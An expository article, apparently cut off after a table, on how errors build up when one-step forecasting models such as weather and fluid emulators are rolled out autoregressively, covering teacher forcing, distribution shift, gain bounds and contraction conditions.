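# Error Accumulation in Autoregressive Forecasting and the Conditions That Keep It Bounded

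## How a one-step forecasting model is run over many steps

Autoregressive forecasting uses a model that predicts one step at a time to forecast a system's distant future. The forecaster gives the model the present state, feeds the prediction back in as if it were the true next state, and repeats this until the forecast reaches the desired date. The method is simple and can run to any length, but every prediction is slightly wrong, and from the second step on the model uses its own predictions as input. An early error therefore affects every later prediction. Sometimes the effect fades within a few steps, and sometimes it grows until the forecast no longer resembles the real system's behavior.

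Forecasts of this kind are in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2026) put the second version of AIFS, its neural network for weather, into operation in May 2026. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) compared seven learned simulators, mostly on fluid flows. In robotics, the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes learned models that predict the outcomes of several possible actions before the robot moves, and *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to rank robot control programs without a physical robot. Language models write text the same way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

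### Three days of temperature

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature at some weather station is always half of today's plus 10 degrees. This rule is the true map, written F:

$$F(x) = 0.5x + 10$$

From 30 °C the station goes to 25, then 22.5, then 21.25, on its way down to 20. Suppose also that someone has fitted a one-step model G to past records, and got the slope right but the constant one degree too high:

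$$G(x) = 0.5x + 11$$

We can check G in two ways. We can give it the true temperature every day and compare its prediction with the next day's reading, which gives the one-step error. Or we can run a rollout, where we give G only the first reading, 30, and then feed each prediction back in as the next input. The rollout error on a given day is how far that day's prediction is from the true temperature.

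| Day | True temperature | G applied to the previous true temperature | One-step error | Rollout of G | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | – | – | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 26 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 1 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21.25 | 22.25 | 1 | 23 | 1.75 |

Given a correct input, G's forecast is always one degree too warm. On day 2, however, the rollout starts from 26 when the true value is 25. The step halves that one-degree error and G adds another degree, so the error grows to 1.5 degrees. On day 3 the same process brings it to 1.75. In this error recurrence, each rollout error is the previous one multiplied by a factor, plus a new one-step error. Here the rollout error gets closer to 2 degrees without ever reaching it. If both rules had a slope of 2 instead of 0.5, the same one-degree error at each step would give rollout errors of 1, 3 and 7, so the one-step error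 alone does not determine the rollout error.

Numerical analysts encountered error accumulation long before machine learning, in methods that solve differential equations in small time steps. The local truncation error is the error from a single step that starts at a correct value, and the global truncation error is the accumulated error at a given time. Unlike a trained network, a standard numerical method has a local error that shrinks at a known rate as the step gets shorter.

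### Training on true inputs, running on predicted ones

The usual way to train G is to collect pairs of successive states from a record of the real system, or from an expensive simulator, and to adjust the model until its average one-step error over those pairs is small. For a record of true states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to minimise is typically

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert G(x_t) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

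where the double bars measure the size of the error. Every input $x_t$ here is a true state. This is teacher forcing. The name suggests a teacher who marks each part of a long exam question and hands the student the right answer before the next part, so that one slip does not spoil the rest. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call it the "implicit standard" for language models and credit it to Jordan in 1986 and to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Part of its appeal is speed. Because all the inputs are already in the record, no step has to wait for the one before it, and a computer can train on a whole sequence in parallel.

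In use there is no teacher. The rollout starts from a true state, $\hat{x}_0 = x_0$, and continues with

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = G(\hat{x}_t)$$

where the hat marks a prediction. After the first step the inputs come from a different population: 26 and 24 in the temperature example, where teacher forcing would supply 25 and 22.5. The difference between the true states in training and the predicted states in a rollout is called distribution shift.

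Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, define the difference between training and forecasting exactly for their learned simulator of an oil reservoir. Across all the starting conditions and well settings that might occur, the true states at step n have one probability distribution and the predicted states have another. Training minimises the error over the distribution of true states, but the forecast's errors occur over the distribution of predicted states. Where the two distributions differ, the training error can greatly understate the forecast error.

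This problem has other names. Etienam and colleagues also call it "covariate shift". *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026), on the simulation of stress fields, uses "exposure bias", the common term in work on language. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues described the problem for machine translation and image captioning in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022) calls it the "distribution shift problem" in learned solvers of partial differential equations, the equations that govern fluids and heat.

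In the temperature example, the shift does no harm because G is wrong by one degree at every temperature. The error grows only because half of the previous error survives each step. A neural network's error can vary much more with its input. The network fits closely where it has training data, but elsewhere its output may be almost anything. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, observed that in long rollouts of learned fluid models, sharp features such as vortex cores blurred and the vortices drifted to the wrong places. The training data may never have contained blurred flows like these, so the fresh error on them can be larger than any one-step test on true flows would suggest, and it adds to the error that persists from earlier steps.

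Park and colleagues tested six trained models on six datasets, with four training-set sizes for each dataset, and compared the average error over the first 11 predicted frames with the average over the full forecast of 46 or 91 frames. The full-forecast error was higher in 140 of 144 cases, by a median factor of 2.04. The error was smaller than the natural variation of the flow across space in 104 cases over the first 11 frames, but in only 53 over the full forecast.

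The model with the best one-step score does not reliably produce the best rollout. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), models with a five-minute time step had the lowest one-step error after teacher forcing, yet 21–30% of their rollouts failed, against 5–20% at coarser time steps. Part of this difference may simply reflect the number of steps, since a five-minute model needs twelve to cover an hour. In *Long-horizon prediction of three-dimensional wall-bounded turbulence with CTA-Swin-UNet and resolvent analysis* (2026), where step length did not differ, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, beat the paper's own model on the first step but then lost accuracy much faster. That comparison used a single starting condition, and the paper's model was better on the first step too when averaged over the whole dataset,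 so the result is only a reason not to trust individual one-step scores.

Distribution shift is a plausible cause in such cases, and an experiment on simulated soft tissue for virtual brain surgery supports this explanation. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026) compared a model trained only by teacher forcing with one that received its own outputs for part of the training. The second model had a lower rollout loss (0.35 versus 1.90) and a lower average maximum error (3.50 versus 6.68 millimetres). However, training on its own outputs may also have made the model carry less of each earlier error into the next step, so the result does not isolate the effect of distribution shift.

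### How to measure an error and its growth

The temperature example needs only one number per day. Real systems need more, and a few terms from linear algebra.

A *state* is the list of numbers that determines what the system does next, given any outside inputs such as controls. At the weather station, the state is a single number, 30. In the reservoir that Etienam and colleagues model, it is the pressure and the shares of water, oil and gas in each of 113,344 grid cells, or 453,376 numbers in total.

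A *norm* measures the size of such a list as a single number. The ordinary norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so an error of (3, 4) has size 5. Other norms give some entries more weight. Etienam and colleagues weight each cell by its pore volume, so that an error counts for more where the rock can hold more fluid. The choice of norm matters because the same step can shrink every error in one norm and enlarge some of them in another.

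The *gain* of a step, also called the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the step can multiply the distance between two nearby inputs. The temperature model sends 25 and 26 to 23.5 and 24, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. When the gain stays below some fixed number less than 1 everywhere, any two trajectories converge, a property called contraction.

For most models the gain varies from state to state, and the *Jacobian* shows how. It is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Take a model of two numbers, $G(p, q) = (2q,\ p^2/16)$. At p = 1 its Jacobian is

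$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1/8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

because the first output changes twice as fast as q and the second an eighth as fast as p. A small input error of (0, 0.01) comes out as (0.02, 0). At p = 4 the entry 1/8 becomes 1/2, and the same model passes on errors differently.

The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For J it is 2, because J maps (0, 1) to (2, 0) and stretches no vector by a larger factor. In the ordinary norm, the gain of a step at a given state is the spectral norm of the step's Jacobian at that state.

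The *spectral radius* of a matrix is the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue, where an eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix scales some vector while keeping it on the same line. J takes (4, 1) to (2, 0.5), exactly half, and its spectral radius is 0.5. The spectral radius determines the long-run growth of errors when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. Applying J to (0, 1) gives (2, 0), and applying it again gives (0, 0.25), so the error doubles on the first step and falls to a quarter of its original size after the second. When the same matrix is applied at every step, errors can therefore grow at first if its spectral norm is above 1, but they eventually shrink if its spectral radius is below 1. In a rollout the Jacobian usually changes from one step to the next, so the spectral radius of any single Jacobian does not determine whether errors grow in the long run.

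### Models that read several past values

Many forecasting models take past states as input along with the current one. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AIFS that takes as input the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and its current state, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Such a model can be written as a map from one state to the next by treating each pair of consecutive atmospheric states as a single state.

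Take a rule that predicts tomorrow's temperature as 1.5 times today's minus 0.5 times yesterday's. Put today's value a and yesterday's value b into one list, and let that list be the state:

$$G(a, b) = (1.5a - 0.5b,\ a)$$

If yesterday's value was 20 and today's is 22, the state is the list (22, 20), called a stacked state. One step gives (23, 22), and another gives (23.5, 23). At each step, the prediction enters at the front, the other value moves back one place, and the oldest drops out. Dong and colleagues describe the same procedure for a window of past fluid snapshots. The gain, the Jacobian and the other concepts apply to the stacked state as before. From the third step on, the two-value input window contains only predictions.

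In the ordinary norm, the gain of a stacked model can never fall below 1, even if its errors shrink in the long run, because the second slot copies a number unchanged and any error in that number keeps its full size for another step. For example, a model that predicts half of today's value and ignores yesterday's becomes $G(a, b) = (0.5a,\ a)$, which has a spectral norm of about 1.12 and a spectral radius of 0.5. Its errors die out quickly, but requiring an ordinary gain below 1 would still rule it out.

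Some models predict several future states in one call. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* does this so that its predictions are fed back as input less often. A step then means one call of the model, however much time it covers. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes each step as predicting a token and appending it to the text. No tokens are dropped, so the state gets longer with every step.

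### What a builder has to settle

Anyone who has to build such a forecast, or judge one, meets these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What happens to an error on its way from one step to a much later one, and how do the errors of many steps add up?
2. What must be true of the model for the total to stay under a fixed limit, however long the rollout?
3. Are many short steps better than a few long ones, or than a single jump to the target date? ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead that moves in steps of 24 hours instead of 6. Six weeks then take 42 steps where they would have taken 168.
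4. Given a trained model, how can one measure its error growth, when the one-step score says so little about it?
5. Can training itself make the errors shrink?
6. What is left to forecast when the true system is chaotic, so that even a perfect model would magnify the smallest error in the starting state?
7. Can anyone prove a limit on the error of a neural network, and is the proven limit small enough to be of use?
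8. How much of this carries over to language models, where an error is a wrong token and there is no obvious way to call it small?

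## How the error grows from step to step

In the temperature example, each rollout error was half the previous one plus a new error of one degree. The same reasoning works for any one-step model, but the factor and the new error are then upper limits rather than exact values.

Write $e_t = \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert$ for the rollout error after t steps. The next rollout error is the distance between $G(\hat{x}_t)$, the model's prediction, and $F(x_t)$, the state the real system moves to. Subtract and add $G(x_t)$, which is what the model would have predicted from the true state:

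$$G(\hat{x}_t) - F(x_t) = [G(\hat{x}_t) - G(x_t)] + [G(x_t) - F(x_t)]$$

The left-hand bracket compares two outputs of the same model, from inputs that lie $e_t$ apart. If the gain of G is at most L, this bracket has size at most $L e_t$. The right-hand bracket is the one-step error at a true state. If it never exceeds ε, then

$$e_{t+1} \le L\, e_t + \varepsilon$$

A rollout that starts from the true state has $e_0 = 0$. The limit is then ε after one step, $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$ after two and $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon$ after three. After T steps the geometric series sums to

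$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $T\varepsilon$ when L is exactly 1. If the starting state is itself off by $e_0$, as a measured state usually is, the limit rises by $L^T e_0$.

### Three regimes

Take a one-step error of 0.01 and three values of the gain:

| Gain L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps | Limit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
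| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With a gain of 0.9, the limit levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, here 0.1, because each step then removes a tenth of the old error, or 0.01, and adds 0.01 of new error. With a gain of 1, the old errors keep their size and the limit grows by 0.01 a step. With a gain of 1.1, the limit grows exponentially. After ten steps the three limits are still within a factor of 2.5 of each other, so a short test may not show which of these cases a model is in.

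The regime also determines how much a more accurate model helps. At a gain of 1.1, the limit on the error reaches 0.5 at step 19 if the one-step error is 0.01, and at step 42 if it is 0.001. At a gain of 1, the same tenfold improvement delays this from step 50 to step 500.

*Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) reports an error that levels off in a learned simulator of a power-grid network. The model's predicted counts were too high by 1.6% after one step, 2.4% after two, 3.2% after five and 3.3% after ten. A recurrence with a gain of 0.5 and a new error of 1.6 at each step gives 1.6, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.2 at the same steps. The paper's figures are average biases over 50 test episodes, not distances between states, and the gain of 0.5 comes from fitting the first two. The later figures still agree well with a mechanism as simple as the one in the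 temperature example.

The oil reservoir model of Etienam and colleagues is in the opposite regime. They put the gain at about 1.15 for gas saturation, the share of the pore space that gas fills. After the 30 steps of their forecast, the formula's upper bound on the error is about 435 times the one-step error, compared with 30 times for a gain of 1.

### Two ways to split the same error

The derivation above inserted $G(x_t)$. Inserting $F(\hat{x}_t)$ works just as well. This is the state the real system would move to if it were in the predicted state:

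$$G(\hat{x}_t) - F(x_t) = [F(\hat{x}_t) - F(x_t)] + [G(\hat{x}_t) - F(\hat{x}_t)]$$

Here the gain of the true map limits the left-hand bracket, and the right-hand bracket is the model's error at a *predicted* state. Both equations are exact and describe the same rollout error. We call the one that uses the gain of G and G's error on true states the learned-gain split, and the one that uses the gain of F and G's error on predicted states the true-gain split.

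In the original temperature example the two coincide, because F and G have the same slope. Suppose instead that the fitted model also has the wrong slope, $G(x) = 0.6x + 9$, while the truth is still $F(x) = 0.5x + 10$. Starting at 20 °C, where the true temperature stays constant, the rollout gives 21, 21.6 and 21.96.

| Day | Rollout error | Learned-gain split: 0.6 × old error + model's error at 20 °C | True-gain split: 0.5 × old error + model's error at the predicted temperature |
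|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 + 1 | 0.5 + 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.96 + 1 | 0.8 + 1.16 |

Held-out data, the records kept back from training, show that 20 °C was followed by 20 °C, which is enough to calculate the error of 1. The errors of 1.1 and 1.16 can't be calculated from these data, because the station was not at 21 or 21.6 °C on those days and the record does not show what would have followed. The learned-gain split does not need such data, because anyone who has G can estimate its gain by evaluating it at any input.

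A simulator can fill the gap in the data, because one can start it from a predicted state and run it forward. *Structured Extrema Errors in Classical Surrogates for Viscous Burgers* (2026) uses the true-gain split in such a setting, with models that imitate a solver for a simple equation of fluid flow. Nobody can start the real atmosphere or a real reservoir from a predicted state.

### Amplification and distribution shift

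People usually attribute the failure of long rollouts either to amplification, where the model magnifies the errors in its own input, or to distribution shift, where the model makes larger errors on predicted states unlike its training data. The first explanation corresponds to the learned-gain split and the second to the true-gain split, so both describe the same quantity.

The table shows the link. The model's error rises by 0.1 for every degree by which its input exceeds 20 °C, and 0.1 is also the difference between the slopes 0.6 and 0.5. More generally, suppose that at a distance r from the true state the model's error is at most $\varepsilon + s r$, so that s measures how fast accuracy worsens away from the true trajectory. The true-gain split then gives

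$$e_{t+1} \le L_F\, e_t + (\varepsilon + s\,e_t) = (L_F + s)\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

where $L_F$ is the gain of the true map. This is the original recurrence with an effective gain of $L_F + s$.

For example, a true system might have a gain of 0.95, and a model of it might have a one-step error of 0.01 on true states. If the model's one-step error is the same everywhere, s is zero and the limit on the accumulated error levels off at 0.2. If s is 0.02, the effective gain is 0.97 and the limit levels off near 0.33. If s is 0.10, the effective gain is 1.05, and the limit reaches about 2.1 after 50 steps and keeps growing. All three models could score the same on held-out data, and the true system damps errors in every case.

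Measuring the gain of the learned model and then adding a further allowance for distribution shift therefore counts part of the growth twice. Etienam and colleagues' theorem on distribution shift leads to the same conclusion. They use the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of true and predicted states, which is roughly the average distance one must move the states of one distribution to turn it into the other. Pairing each predicted state with the true state from the same starting point is one way to match the two distributions, so the distance between them can be no larger than the rollout error. Their bound on this distance is the same $\varepsilon(L^n - 1)/(L - 1)$.

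The equivalence also applies to remedies. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) attributes failures to distribution drift, and notes that a model becomes more robust but somewhat less accurate if its prediction depends less on the current state. Weakening that dependence lowers the gain of G, and the loss of accuracy is a larger ε.

### Where the bound comes from, and which gain it uses

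Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for programs that learn to act by trial and reward and plan with a learned model. They extended a slightly looser 2015 result by Venkatraman and colleagues to systems with random transitions. Their proof uses both splits and keeps the smaller of the two gains, which is valid because they require ε to hold at every state, including predicted ones. If ε comes from held-out data, the bound must use the learned gain, even when the true gain is smaller.

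Asadi and colleagues also showed that the bound can be exact. It is exact when the true map multiplies the state by a constant and the model does the same but adds a fixed offset, as in the first temperature example.

In an experiment, they trained networks to predict two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, while capping the size of the network's weights to limit its gain. They then trained a control program inside each model and tested it on the real task. An intermediate cap worked best. The recurrence suggests this is because a very tight cap prevents the model from fitting the true map, which raises ε, while a loose cap allows a large L. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in neural solvers for physical equations, where training on rollouts increased the one-step error but reduced the rollout error.

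Papers from 2026 state the same bound with different gains. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* uses the learned gain. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* and *Beyond Myopic World Models* use the true gain, so they require a limit on the model's error at the states the rollouts visit, or at every state. *Beyond Myopic World Models* adds that true gains above 1 are normal in control tasks that involve chaos or physical contact.

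*IADR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the two gains, which makes the bound safe but looser than necessary. For gains of 1 or more, it also replaces the geometric sum with the simpler $T L^{T-1}$. With a gain of 1.1 and an ε of 0.01, this raises the error bound after 50 steps from 11.6 to 53. The proof also assumes that predicted states stay within the set of realistic states where ε holds. Not every model meets this condition. In one of the paper's tests on shrinking circles, a rival network's predictions ended with an error of about $4.7 \times 10^{10}$, against 0.022 for the paper's model.

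### Injected and amplified error

A limit on the size of an error leaves out its direction. To keep the direction, write $\delta_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$ for the rollout error as a vector and $d_t = G(x_t) - F(x_t)$ for the one-step error as a vector. As long as $\delta_t$ is small, multiplying it by $J_t$, the Jacobian of G at the true state, gives a good approximation to what the model does to it:

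$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\delta_t + d_t$$

Starting from zero, three steps give

$$\delta_3 \approx d_2 + J_2 d_1 + J_2 J_1 d_0$$

and T steps give

$$\delta_T \approx \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \left(J_{T-1} J_{T-2} \cdots J_{i+1}\right) d_i$$

where the last one-step error, $d_{T-1}$, has no Jacobian in front of it. Every one-step error enters the sum once, and the Jacobian product of all the later steps carries it to the end. The $d_i$ are the injected error, which each step adds afresh. The Jacobian products determine the amplified error, that is, what the model has made of those additions by the time the forecast ends. A forecast can go wrong through either. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) uses such products as a diagnostic, and cautions that they do not capture how a larger error evolves once the rollout has left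 the reference path.

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, found a case in which nearly all of the early error was injected. They trained 29 models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem in one dimension. In 27 of them, the network estimates a rate of change and a numerical integrator uses it to advance the state by a short time, mostly 0.001 units. Such a step hardly changes the state, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix and passes earlier errors on almost unchanged. The one-step error also hardly changes from one step to the next, so the error after T steps is a sum of T almost equal vectors and should be about T times the first one. The measured errors followed this rule closely at 2 and 11 steps, scattered around it at 101 and departed from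 it at 1,001, about where the approximation stops applying. The two models that predicted the next state directly departed from it much sooner, one after about 10 steps and the other after about 100, because their Jacobians magnified errors strongly.

Both the model and the true system may amplify errors. To separate the two causes, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, take the model's measured one-step errors $d_i$ and carry them forward with the Jacobians of the true map, which they can compute because a numerical solver serves as the truth. The result is the error of a hypothetical model that has the same one-step errors but propagates them as the true system would. Dividing the actual rollout error by this hypothetical error gives the amplification ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds no growth of its own. A ratio above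 1 comes from the difference between the model's Jacobians and the true map's, which plays the same role as s in the effective gain.

After 123 steps on a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a small ResNet had an actual error and an imaginary error of 0.07 each, while a small plain convolutional network had an imaginary error of 0.13 and an actual error of 0.84. Most of the convolutional network's error therefore came from amplifying errors more than the true system would have, while the ResNet could improve only by making smaller one-step errors. The median ratio of actual to imaginary error ranged from 0.88 to 33 across the 14 small configurations. One larger network had a ratio of 0.48, so it damped its errors more than the true system would have.

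To test whether the ratio is useful in practice, Bangera and Gupta retrained the models to match the true Jacobians more closely. The rollout error fell by more than 10% in all 20 training runs that started from a ratio of at least 4, and in only 1 of the 34 that started from 1.25 or less. They chose these thresholds after seeing the results, but nearby thresholds also separate the runs. All the networks were small, and the systems were one-dimensional.

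### Constant bias and random errors

The sum of injected errors depends on whether they point the same way. If the state is a single number and the gain is exactly 1, a model that is too high by 0.01 at every step has an error of 0.5 after 50 steps. If the model is equally likely to be too high or too low by 0.01, independently at each step, most of the errors cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) error after 50 steps is $0.01\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.07. Over T steps, the error from a constant bias grows in proportion to T, while the typical error from independent random errors grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

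Real errors are a mixture. *vAttention* (2025), on a faster approximation to one of the operations inside language models, gives the formula for a mixture in a simple random-walk model. If each error has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean squared error after n steps is

$$n^2\mu^2 + n\sigma^2$$

If μ is 0.001 and σ is just under 0.01, the bias accounts for only 1% of the one-step mean squared error and is easy to overlook. After about 100 steps it contributes as much as the random part, and after 1,000 steps ten times as much.

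At other gains, random errors add up to a smaller total than constant ones, but the gain still determines whether the total levels off or grows exponentially. With a gain of 0.9, constant errors of 0.01 level off at a total of 0.1, and random errors of the same size at about 0.023. With a gain of 1.1, the total after 50 steps is 11.6 for constant errors and about 2.6 for random ones, and both keep growing exponentially.

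When time steps are short, a neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it receives nearly the same state at consecutive steps and tends to make nearly the same error. Ainslie and colleagues' linear growth depends on this repetition. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) likewise found a small error in a consistent direction at each step. These errors moved the forecast steadily away from the training data, which made the network less accurate and the forecast drift faster. In the recurrence, the bias produces the first deviation, and a positive s then makes it grow faster. The paper argues that adding noise to the inputs during training, a common remedy, would help little here because random fluctuation was not the main problem.

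### Why the formula usually overstates the error

The formula for $e_T$ rests on several worst-case assumptions. The first is that every step has the largest gain. Suppose a system alternates between gains of 1.1 and 0.9, with a one-step error of 0.01. Using the larger gain throughout gives an upper bound of 11.6 after 50 steps. Using the actual gains gives 0.42, because each pair of steps multiplies any earlier error by 0.99.

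*On Training in Imagination* (2026) measured the effect of such worst-case values in a related problem, how to divide training samples when a program learns inside a learned model. Replacing the actual sensitivities with worst-case ones raised the median residual of its formula from 0.074 to 0.684 over nine configurations. The paper concludes that a worst-case bound can certify that an error is acceptable but poorly predicts the error's size.

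The formula also treats every error as if it pointed in the direction that the model stretches most. A linear model whose Jacobian is the matrix J from the previous section turns an error of (a, b) into (2b, a/8). Its gain in the ordinary norm is 2, so with one-step errors of size 0.01 the formula gives a bound of 10.2 after ten steps. But an error that J doubles on one step shrinks to an eighth on the next. The rollout error therefore never exceeds 0.03 if the one-step error is always (0, 0.01), and it stays below 0.014 if the one-step error is always (0.01, 0). A contraction metric weights the two components differently and gives a bound much closer to these values.

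Cancellation between one-step errors lowers the total further, but the formula adds their sizes as if they all pointed the same way. Finally, the formula's total grows without limit when L is 1 or more, whereas most physical systems stay within a certain range. If the forecast stays within that range too, the error cannot exceed its width. Ainslie and colleagues saw this in the two models that predicted the next state directly. Their errors grew quickly, then levelled off at the typical distance between two unrelated states of the system, by which point the forecasts had lost all connection with the starting state.

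## Conditions that keep the accumulated error bounded

If the gain is below 1 everywhere, the bound on the rollout error levels off. A neural network's gain varies from state to state, but it is enough for the gain to stay below 1 in a region around the true trajectory that also contains the rollout.

### A tube around the true trajectory

Suppose that G's one-step error is at most ε at every true state, and let ρ be some number below 1. Draw a ball of radius

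$$r = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

around each true state. Together the balls form a tube around the true trajectory. Suppose also that a convex region contains the whole tube, and that the Jacobian of G has a spectral norm of at most ρ at every point of that region. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Then a rollout that starts from the true state never leaves the tube, however long it runs.

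The proof goes one step at a time. At the start the rollout error is zero. If after t steps it is still at most r, the predicted state lies in the ball around $x_t$, and the straight line from $x_t$ to $\hat{x}_t$ lies in the region. Adding up the model's response along that line gives

$$G(\hat{x}_t) - G(x_t) = \int_0^1 J(x_t + c\,\delta_t)\,\delta_t\;dc$$

where $\delta_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$ and c runs from 0 at the true state to 1 at the predicted one. Unlike the Jacobian approximation in the previous section, this equation is exact for errors of any size. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, use the same identity to treat a nonlinear system much like a linear one. The Jacobian stretches $\delta_t$ by at most ρ everywhere on the line, so the difference has size at most ρr. The new one-step error adds at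 most ε:

$$e_{t+1} \le \rho r + \varepsilon = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{1-\rho} + \varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho} = r$$

The next prediction is therefore inside the next ball, and the argument repeats.

The proof needs a convex region so that the straight line between any two inputs stays where the bound on the Jacobian holds. Suppose a model predicts 20 °C after any temperature up to 20 °C, and 30 °C after any temperature from 21 °C upwards, with a steep rise in between. Its Jacobian is zero on both flat parts, but the inputs 20 °C and 21 °C give predictions 10 degrees apart because the line between them crosses the steep part. The tube is enough for comparing a rollout with its own true trajectory, since each ball is convex. We need the larger convex region when we compare two trajectories that are far apart.

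The theorem requires the tube to fit inside the region where the Jacobian bound holds, because the bound no longer limits the error once the rollout leaves that region. Let the true map be $F(x) = x^2$ and let the true state stay at 0. The model is $G(x) = x^2 + \varepsilon$, so its one-step error is ε everywhere. Its Jacobian is 2x, which is zero at the true state, the strongest damping possible. Between −0.25 and 0.25 the gain is at most 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the tube has a radius of 0.2 and fits inside this region, so the theorem applies. The rollout runs 0.1, 0.11, 0.112 and settles near 0.113. If ε is 0.3, the tube no longer fits. The rollout runs 0.3, 0.39, 0.45, passes 1 at the tenth step, reaches 5.1 at the thirteenth, and continues to grow without bound.

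In this example, no choice of region lets the tube fit once ε exceeds 0.125, but the rollout does not escape until ε exceeds 0.25. Because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, it cannot be used to determine whether the rollout escapes for ε between these values.

The proof is unchanged if the starting state has an error of up to r. If the starting error $e_0$ is larger than r, the tube needs a radius of $e_0$. The effect of that error shrinks to at most $\rho^t e_0$ after t steps, so the rollout drifts back towards the smaller tube.

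All of this uses the learned-gain split. With the true-gain split, the Jacobian of F has to be small throughout the tube instead, and the model's error has to stay within ε there too.

A model that satisfies the condition cannot be accurate for every system. Run it from two different true states, in a convex region that holds both tubes. The two rollouts converge, and each stays within r of its own true trajectory, so the two true trajectories must eventually come within 2r of each other. Turned around, if two real trajectories stay a distance D apart for good, the one-step error must somewhere be at least

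$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{(1-\rho)\,D}{2}$$

With D = 10 and ρ = 0.9, that is 0.5. A chaotic system drives nearby trajectories apart, so an accurate model of it cannot be contracting.

### Why ordinary distance is often too strict

Consider a forecaster that computes each value from the previous two:

$$x(t) = 0.5\,x(t-1) + 0.3\,x(t-2)$$

Suppose the true system follows $y_t = 0.5y_{t-1} + 0.3y_{t-2}$, and the model has the same coefficients but adds an extra 0.01 at each step. The forecast error then follows $e_t = 0.5e_{t-1} + 0.3e_{t-2} + 0.01$. Its first three values are 0.01, 0.015 and 0.0205, and it approaches 0.05, the solution of $e = 0.5e + 0.3e + 0.01$.

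The tube theorem cannot confirm this. With the two latest values stacked into one state, the Jacobian is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The companion matrix of the model $x_t = 0.5x_{t-1} + 0.3x_{t-2}$ has eigenvalues that solve $\lambda^2 = 0.5\lambda + 0.3$. They are about 0.85 and −0.35, so the spectral radius is 0.85 and errors die out in the long run. But the matrix's spectral norm is about 1.13, so an upper bound on the error that uses this norm as the gain per step grows exponentially.

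The trouble again comes from the second slot, which copies a value unchanged. An error of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 1) after one step. Ordinary distance counts the copy as heavily as a fresh error, although it can affect the future only through the coefficient 0.3. So let us weight the second slot by 0.3:

$$\lVert (a, b) \rVert_M = \sqrt{a^2 + 0.3\,b^2}$$

Now an error of (1, 0) has size 1 and becomes (0.5, 1), of size $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.3}$, about 0.74. An error of (0, 1) has size 0.55 and becomes (0.3, 0), of size 0.3. No error grows in this norm. The largest factor in any direction is 0.852, which equals the spectral radius, so no other weighting could give a smaller one. Because the newest value has weight 1, its error cannot exceed the weighted size, and the bound on that error levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.852), or 0.068.

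| Step | Actual error | Limit from ordinary distance | Limit from weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 30 | 0.068 |

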